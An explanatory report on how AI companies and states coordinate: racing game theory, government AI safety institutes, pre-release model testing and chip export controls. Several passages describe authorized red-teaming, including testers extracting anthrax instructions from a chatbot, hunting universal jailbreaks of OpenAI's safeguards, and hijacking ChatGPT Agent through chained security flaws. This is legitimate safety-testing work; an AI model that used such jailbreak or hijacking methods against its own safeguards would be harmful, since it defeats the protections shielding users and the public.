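# Existing AI coordination mechanisms: safety institutes, model evaluations and chip export controls, and what they achieve

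## Why AI developers and states might need to coordinate

A handful of companies compete to release the most capable AI models, and the United States and China compete to lead in advanced AI. Governments and companies have three main tools for managing this competition: state institutes that test models, pre-release evaluations, and export controls on advanced AI chips. All three mainly target frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

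These tools respond to a worry that competition leads developers to take less care than they would like. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and repairing weak safeguards take time, and a company that spends that time may lose customers and investors to one that does not. A race, in this sense, is competition in which each developer or state fears that it will lose its position if it takes more care. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the "intense competitive pressure" that keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei.

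### Two developers and a month of testing

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model ready. Each can test it for a month or release it immediately. The table shows how much each developer likes each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing, because a month alone on the market is valuable. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. Rushing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The same holds for B. Both therefore rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither developer is reckless or wrong about the danger. Promising to test does not help, because each developer gains by breaking the promise.

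A penalty of 2 for rushing, such as a fine or a lost government contract, would make testing the better choice. A developer that rushes alone would get 2 instead of 4, and if both rush, each would get 0. Testing would give a developer 3, compared with 2 for rushing, if the other tests, and 1, compared with 0, if the other rushes. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, because rushing never gains a developer more than 1. But developers have to expect the penalty to be enforced. If only half of those that rush are penalized, the expected penalty is 1, and testing and rushing have the same expected payoff.

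Suppose instead that there is no penalty, but rushing alone is worth only 2 because an accident with an untested model would badly hurt the company that released it. A now prefers to test if B tests (3 against 2), but still prefers to rush if B rushes (2 against 1). This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, in which each developer will test if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to test. Good evidence about the other side can therefore be enough to get both to test, without a fine. Such evidence does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gains by rushing even if it is certain that its rival will test.

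### Which game is it?

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States and China face an assurance game, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does too. The paper considers a race between them for superintelligence, AI so capable that it would bring decisive military advantage. It argues that pursuing such a large advantage invites a preemptive attack from the rival, raises the chance of losing control of the system, and puts enormous power in a few hands at home, so each side should prefer that nobody builds it. In the paper's illustrative scores, each state gets 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With those scores, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

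The numbers are only illustrative, and the same paper gives an example with the opposite result. In that example, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, so it builds the system.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a picture of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe they risk if the winner gains a sizeable advantage. In the extreme case where a rival will go ahead regardless and its disaster would strike everyone, holding back protects nobody. The main question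 is therefore whether restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely.

Companies at least talk as if they were in an assurance game. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," Hassabis replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a written commitment along these lines. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment, citing a collective action problem, and added commitments that depend on competitors. If it has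 strong evidence that all rivals with comparable models can show that they are keeping catastrophic risk under control, Anthropic will match them, and will delay its own models until it can.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds. A developer that is ahead also has its own reasons to favor a general slowdown. When Amodei called for one in September (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

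### The racing model and what rivals know

The two-developer example allows only a yes-or-no choice, but the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each developer choose how much care to take. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

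Some of the results are what one would guess. Danger rises with enmity and falls as skill matters more, and extra teams usually make things worse. The surprise concerns information. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Skill matters more, bitter rivals (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | Skill matters less, milder rivals (µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
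| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its gap over the runner-up, or at 1 if the gap is larger than *e*. If a rival is close behind, the leader therefore takes almost no precautions. A team that knows no one's capability cannot tell that the race is close. But in the right-hand column, once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' lowers the danger, so less knowledge is not always safer.

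This seems to count against institutes and testing, which exist to produce knowledge about what AI systems can do. How much it does depends partly on who gets the knowledge, since an institute can inform its own government without informing a company's rivals. It also depends on the model's assumption that teams choose only once, so no team can see another cut corners and respond.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment and respond to each other's choices. The risk of disaster grows the further the leader gets above a safety threshold, which rises steadily. In the model, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only mutual pacing is. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, pacing becomes harder to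 sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

Even so, transparency does not always help. In a companion model where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that faster detection can at first undo an early stop, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* describes a similar tension between states, which may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. The effect seems to depend on the kind of information. News that a rival is close behind can be dangerous, while cooperation in an assurance game requires prompt news that a rival has kept its side of a bargain.

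### Why cooperation may be easier than the model suggests

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that a race to the bottom on safety can happen but is less inevitable than simple models suggest. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and retaliate when others don't show it, which is impossible in a game played once. Being first may also be worth less than the models assume, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research. Other industries where companies profit from moving quickly, such as pharmaceuticals, have not seen a general collapse in product safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised minimum safety standards.

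They argue that a company should cooperate when *p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* is greater than *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*. Here *p* is the probability that the other side cooperates, *a* is the value of mutual cooperation, *b* of cooperating alone, *c* of defecting alone and *d* of mutual defection. Five changes therefore favor cooperation: more trust that the other side will cooperate, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse outcome if both sides defect. With the scores of the first example (3, 1, 4 and 2), the left side is 1 less than the right at every value of *p*, so more trust cannot make cooperation the better choice unless the scores also change.

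The historical examples in Askell and colleagues' paper suggest that governments might have to make the change. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry body that has a better reputation than the chemical industry's scheme, Responsible Care, possibly because it is backed by a government regulator with real sanctions. Askell and colleagues also list reasons AI is a harder case: customers cannot judge a model's safety, much of the harm falls on outsiders, and companies can move abroad. They add that very rapid development would make the race more like a game played only once. This matters more now than in 2019, since the employees who signed the 2026 statement did so because they thought AI might soon automate AI research.

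### Three mechanisms, by agreement and by denial

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (the UK institute, or AISI). The US Commerce Department announced its own institute the same month. That institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the US centre, or CAISSI). An international network of institutes has existed since November 2024.

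A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release. It may be run by the company or by a third-party evaluator, which can be a government body, university or private group. Many companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, that November, leading companies agreed to government testing of models before release.

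An export control forbids sending specified goods or technology abroad without a government licence. In October 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls target compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Japan and the Netherlands, home to important makers of chip machinery, introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

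Companies and partner governments take part in safety institutes and model testing largely by agreement, because they expect to benefit or because others are taking part. Chip controls restrict China's access to chips without needing its consent, and they reduce what China can do without changing what it wants. The controls also depend on agreement among the allies, which is strained because each supplier could profit by selling what the others withhold.

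The racing model gives a rough idea of how denial could raise or lower the leader's safety, which equals the gap divided by enmity (Δ/*e*). With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.8. If controls widen the gap to 0.6 but raise enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.6. The effect on the country left behind is just as uncertain. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, which favours denial. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points the other way, reporting that a player's position in the race influenced how unsafely it chose to develop. But the race was short and stylised, and the finding came from exploratory analysis, so it is weak evidence at most.

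### Five possible effects

These mechanisms could alter the race in several ways. The most modest is that a government or company learns something about a model's dangers that it would otherwise have missed. A company may also change its behaviour, for example by repairing a safeguard or withholding a feature because of what a tester found. Better knowledge does not always lead to such changes, because a company can read a worrying report and release the model anyway. A third possible effect is that a release, or progress at the frontier as a whole, comes later than it would have done. This also needs its own evidence, because a developer can fix a flaw without delaying a release.

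A change in relative position is a shift in who leads and by how much. A common measure is capability lag, which is how many months after the leading models another group's models reach the same test scores. Chip controls are the mechanism aimed most directly at this effect. The last effect is greater trust between governments, with each becoming surer that the other will keep to a bargain. Gains in relative position may reduce trust, since a country cut off from chips has less reason to believe that its rival wants restraint on both sides.

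## The case that state institutes give governments knowledge they would otherwise lack

Supporters of AI safety institutes argue that no rule or agreement about AI can work until governments can measure AI systems for themselves. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards on any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If only developers can test for this, the government has to rely on the companies it regulates to tell it which models qualify, and a company in a race has reason to conclude that its own model does not. Similarly, states cannot hold each other to an agreed limit if they cannot check compliance. Fines do not solve this problem, since they deter only developers that expect to be caught.

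Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) has made a broader claim, telling Parliament that only countries with a deep understanding of AI will be able to build the capacity they need to serve their citizens.

Car safety offers one picture of what a mature AI institute might look like, a comparison Garance Burke of the Associated Press draws in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI institutes also run tests, but they only sometimes publish the results and mostly have no power to set binding standards.

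A legislature can make companies liable for the harm they cause, or order them to hire outside auditors, without running its own laboratory, so the argument is too strong as it stands. It is more plausible that when a rule depends on what a model can do, the government needs someone it trusts to find out and staff who can tell good evidence from bad.

### Britain's institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research directorate inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before their release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and researches ways to make AI safer, partly through more than £15 million in grants. In May 2026, a reporter for The Star watched four of its experts trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax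 (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. DSIT's *Performance report* attributes the change to a focus on protecting national security from AI risks. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, responded with *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, which cites the renamed institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. AI Now considers such uses a security risk in themselves, because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

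No law requires companies to show the institute anything. It relies on developers' goodwill, and only legislation could change that, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. In reply, the minister described the institute as committed to "rigorous, scientific research" into the most serious emerging risks (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

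The institute has no powers over AI developers, so it relies on agreements with them. DSIT (2026) reports in its annual accounts that the institute has secured access agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. It also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. One advantage of this arrangement is that a company's engineers may talk more freely to people who cannot fine them. But the institute can lose voluntary access, as it did for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked companies to withhold new models from it.

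The institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among its main successes, because the government pays less than the companies do. Some staff also take their expertise further into government. In September 2026 Jade Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). A drawback of recruiting from industry is that the people best able to judge a company's model have often worked for that company or its rivals, and may want to again.

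Burke's figures suggest that the institute's annual budget is about $80 million, or £60 million. In October 2026 the UK government promised it another £120 million ($161 million), as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even spread over four years, the new money would come to about $40 million a year, four times what the US centre receives.

### Inspect and the Frontier AI Trends Report

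The institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, free software for writing and running tests of AI models. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model and a rule for scoring the answers. The procedure can be a single question or can let the model work through many steps with tools such as a command line. Inspect runs the tasks, records each step and calculates the scores. The tester can run the same test on another company's model by changing little more than the model's name in the settings.

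Two governments can disagree about a model simply because they tested it differently. Using the same software and the same tasks rules out some of those differences. In November 2024 the institute published dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its own evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. A test run on shared software can still be flawed, however, and a flaw in a popular test will mislead everyone who uses it.

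The institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. It drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The news site DIGIT summarised some of the main results:

| Task | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks | Under 9% success | About 50% success |
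| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% success | Over 40% success |
| Expert-level cybersecurity tasks, needing up to ten years' experience | None completed | First one completed |

The institute also estimated that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.8 times in a year and eightfold in two. If a ministry planned its cyber defences around what models can do today, those plans would be badly out of date before most public projects finish. The report's own figures are now a year old, so they have the same problem.

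More recently, the AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This lag gives governments a rough estimate of how long they have to prepare after a dangerous cyber ability first appears and before anyone can download a model that has it.

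### Three names in three years

The US centre began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), described the new centre to its own advisers and staff as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

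The current name, CAISSI, dates from autumn 2026. By then the federal government had adopted "super intelligence", the "SI" in the name, as its term for AI in general. Some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The first renaming changed the centre's purpose, at least on paper, but the second seems to have been mostly a change of vocabulary.

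Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and removed him within days. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over that month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). In November the post was still empty, and Arvind Raman, the head of the parent agency, was filling in.

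The centre has also largely stopped publishing. In June 2026 administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo covered in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order set up a classified process for assessing the cyber abilities of advanced models. Some results may reasonably be kept secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, but that reason does not obviously cover everything the centre used to publish.

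Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the order's aim of protecting critical infrastructure but asked the White House to let the centre publish wherever possible. He argued in a letter, released with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask why the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. His letter (Khanna, 2026) quotes from a joint British and American evaluation carried out in July, so at least one result became public after the June order. By November, Burke was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

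CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year. A draft federal AI bill would have authorised $100 million for it, but a House spending committee had set a ceiling of $20 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies may want this because a respected government tester could spare them a patchwork of other demands, and because CAISI has no power to punish them.

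### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, two former officials told Burke that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

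Critics think the move threatens the centre's independence because political staff could alter or bury unwelcome findings to please the technology industry, even on subjects as serious as biological weapons. Others think it could give a small and neglected unit more prominence, and perhaps more money. White House staff can overlook even an excellent report from a Commerce Department agency, but they would find it harder to ignore an official working nearby.

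The two readings are compatible, and the events of 2026 give some support to the first. The administration removed a director and stopped publications before it moved anyone, so it evidently could interfere with the centre where it was. The second reading has less support so far, because the centre's allocation was still $10 million in November, though that was only weeks after news of the plan and too soon for a new budget.

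How much the move matters depends on who needs the knowledge. A shorter chain of command could help the president's advisers understand a dangerous model, provided staff still feel able to bring bad news. But Congress, companies and foreign governments cannot rely on findings they never see, and they have less reason to trust the ones they do see if the White House decides which to release. In an assurance game, a developer needs credible evidence that its rivals are taking care, and secret tests cannot provide it.

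### Elsewhere, research more often than power

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like the UK institute, and many of those bodies had British help. Such bodies generally do research but have no power, with the European Union's AI Office the main exception.

| Body | Where it sits | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Since August 2026, the Commission can use it to demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine developers |
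| Japan's institute | A government agency for information technology | None; writes guides to testing and safety |
| Singapore's institute | Nanyang Technological University | None; does research and develops tests |
| Korea's institute | A state electronics research institute | None of its own; the science ministry enforces Korea's AI law |
| Canada's institute | The federal industry department | None; funds and carries out research, with C$50 million over five years |
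| India's institute | A network of universities and other partners under the IT ministry | None; does research |

The European example shows that a law can come before measurement and create the means for it. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, when the AI Office was only a few months old, and the Act gave the office a right to access models. The UK institute still has no such right. But a right to test models is of little use without people who know how to test them, and there the UK has a head start.

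### What governments have known or done because an institute existed

A fair test of the argument is whether a government has known or done something it would not have without an institute. The clearest example of new knowledge is from 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that autumn. The AI Security Institute announced the evaluation in November. Neither government could have bought or downloaded the model before its release, so without the institutes they would have had to rely on what Anthropic told them. It is much harder to find a decision that either government made differently as a result.

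It is easier to trace how politicians have used test results for Chinese models. The US centre published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported serious security vulnerabilities and compared the models' abilities with those of American models. Budd used that work to argue for the centre's value. The joint evaluation in July 2026 covered Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Within weeks, Khanna cited the result in questions to the commerce secretary.

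Congress therefore had evidence from a government laboratory that it could use to hold the administration to account. This benefit is real but modest, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight and a university or private group with enough compute could also have tested them. The institutes mainly added official authority, which probably matters more to legislators than to engineers. Both letters were also partly complaints that such evidence was becoming scarce.

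In the most recent and most consequential case, the UK institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The directors believed that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

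The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The government announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and proposed four international guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Britain will seek agreement on them when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

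The letter had other causes besides the institute. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. Burnham told the committee that some people in the labs were worried and wanted governments to intervene. A cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, which the government suspects involved AI, added urgency. The letter's central fact was also already public, since more than a thousand employees of AI companies had openly raised the prospect of automated AI research in July.

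The institute could offer a judgement from people who work for the government. A prime minister who hears a warning from the head of an AI company has to wonder whether the company would gain from a slowdown, as Karpf did when Amodei called for one. The institute's directors have no product to sell, and their staff have tested the models. This case seems to be the best evidence so far that an institute can affect what a government does, although the results are still only plans and proposals. Burnham has asked companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, but for now they can decline.

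## The case that testing before release makes releases safer

The main argument for pre-deployment evaluation is that problems are easier to fix before release. A company can still retrain the model or add a safeguard without disrupting anyone else. After release, customers come to depend on the model and attackers have time to study it. If the model is open-weight, the company cannot recall copies people have downloaded.

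Fixing a model after its release can disrupt the people who use it. In June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing export controls on them. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking and electronic spying agency, lost access to Mythos 5 for a time, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

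A test can also make a company want to delay a release. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious fault. A fault discovered after release would cost the company 40, and holding the model back to fix it would cost 5. Without a test, the expected loss from releasing is 4, so the company releases. If a test shows that the fault is real, that loss rises to 40, so the company waits without being ordered to. But this works only if the company bears enough of the harm. If nine-tenths of the damage falls on other people, the company loses only 4 by releasing a model it knows is faulty, which is less than the 5 it would lose by waiting.

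Government testers may know things about weapons and hacking that companies do not, and they gain nothing from an early launch, though a company's own staff can run many of the same tests. The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards partly to help developers make their systems more secure.

### From agreement to release

In Britain and the United States, companies choose whether to take part, so an evaluation starts with an agreement on access. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave the US institute access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for telling the public about the tests. NIST announced at the time that the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies in return.

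Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, the centre announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The government's web page about the new agreements disappeared soon afterwards, and officials gave no immediate explanation, according to a Reuters story carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

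The version of a model that customers use refuses many harmful requests, which can hide what the model is able to do. Developers therefore often give the US centre versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from other agencies taking part. The time available for testing varies a lot. The UK institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards for several months in 2025, while a US executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access to some models.

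The testers first measure dangerous abilities, usually in separate areas:

- For cyber abilities, they set the model loose on practice computer systems with known weaknesses and see how far it can break in without help.
- For biology, they ask it to plan laboratory work or work out why an experiment failed, and specialists judge whether the answers would help someone make a weapon.
- For autonomy, they give it long tasks, such as writing software or running AI experiments, to see how much it can do unsupervised.

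Running older models on the same tasks helps testers judge how much danger the new one adds. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 this way, area by area, before its release in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises the results.

Then the testers turn the safeguards back on and attack them. They mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on almost any forbidden request. An attacker who wants help with a long project needs many answers, so a universal method is far more useful than a trick that works once. Each set of tests is of little use without the other, because a model with dangerous abilities may still be safe enough to release if its safeguards hold, and a weak model may need few safeguards.

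The testers report their findings to the company. In a good arrangement, they report each fault as they find it, the company repairs it, and they attack the model again. The company then decides whether to release the model, and neither the UK institute nor the US centre can block the release.

### How a safety framework ties a result to an action

A safety framework typically names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold. It also assigns someone in the company to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

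Suppose the threshold for biology is the point at which a model could seriously help a novice make a known pathogen. If tests show that a model is clearly below that point, the company can release it with ordinary safeguards. If tests show that it is above that point, or can't rule this out, the company first has to add stronger safeguards, such as a second AI system that watches for dangerous conversations and better protection against theft of the model. If testers can still get past these, the company is supposed to delay the release and keep improving them.

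Deciding all this early is useful because a company a week from launch has a strong incentive to conclude that its model is safe. But the company still sets the thresholds, judges whether it has met them and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Outside testing limits this somewhat, because a company can hardly call its safeguards adequate after a government laboratory has shown it a universal jailbreak, though it can still set the threshold so high that the jailbreak does not matter.

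### Faults that testers found and OpenAI fixed

The most detailed success story comes from OpenAI, whose *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes how testers from both governments found faults in the company's products and how the company repaired them.

In May 2025, the UK institute began trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. OpenAI gave the institute prototype safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the step-by-step reasoning of the AI systems that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep testing. The two teams met about once a week until after the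 launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

The UK institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained the programs that flag dangerous content. Some of the weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out unchecked. By the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

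The American testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. At first the testers thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

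The American case is weaker evidence for testing before release than it first appears. The US centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff understand the design, but it attacked the product after OpenAI had released it, so users were exposed to the flaws for a while. OpenAI concludes that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single evaluation before launch.

OpenAI has an interest in making this work look good, but NIST also credits the US centre's evaluations with security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is harder to tell what would have happened without the governments' tests. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, which might have revealed some of the same faults. The British testers also had information and privileges that real attackers lack, so attackers might never have found some of these faults. Testers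 get such access partly because it lets a small team find in weeks what outsiders might need much longer to discover.

These cases are good evidence that outside testers can get faults fixed, sometimes before release. They are much weaker evidence that testing leads developers to delay a launch, because OpenAI does not report holding back either one.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its third section gave agencies 60 days to set up a new kind of review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, share the lead. The order does not name the US centre and gives its parent agency only a consulting role.

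| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Agencies measure models' cyber abilities with classified tests | The three lead agencies, after consulting others |
| Designation | A model above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others |
| Government access | Agencies can examine a covered model for up to 30 days | The developer, which can decline |
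| Early access | Chosen "trusted partners" get the model | The developer and the government together |
| Wider release | Other customers get the model | The developer |

In the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", which may be well before its public release. Press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' early access. If that also lasted 30 days, a model could be ready for two months before ordinary customers saw it.

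The partners' early access could make a release safer even if the developer doesn't change the model. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get help with cyber defence, including access to covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute repairs. If the hospitals and banks install those repairs before the model's general release, attackers will have fewer flaws to exploit.

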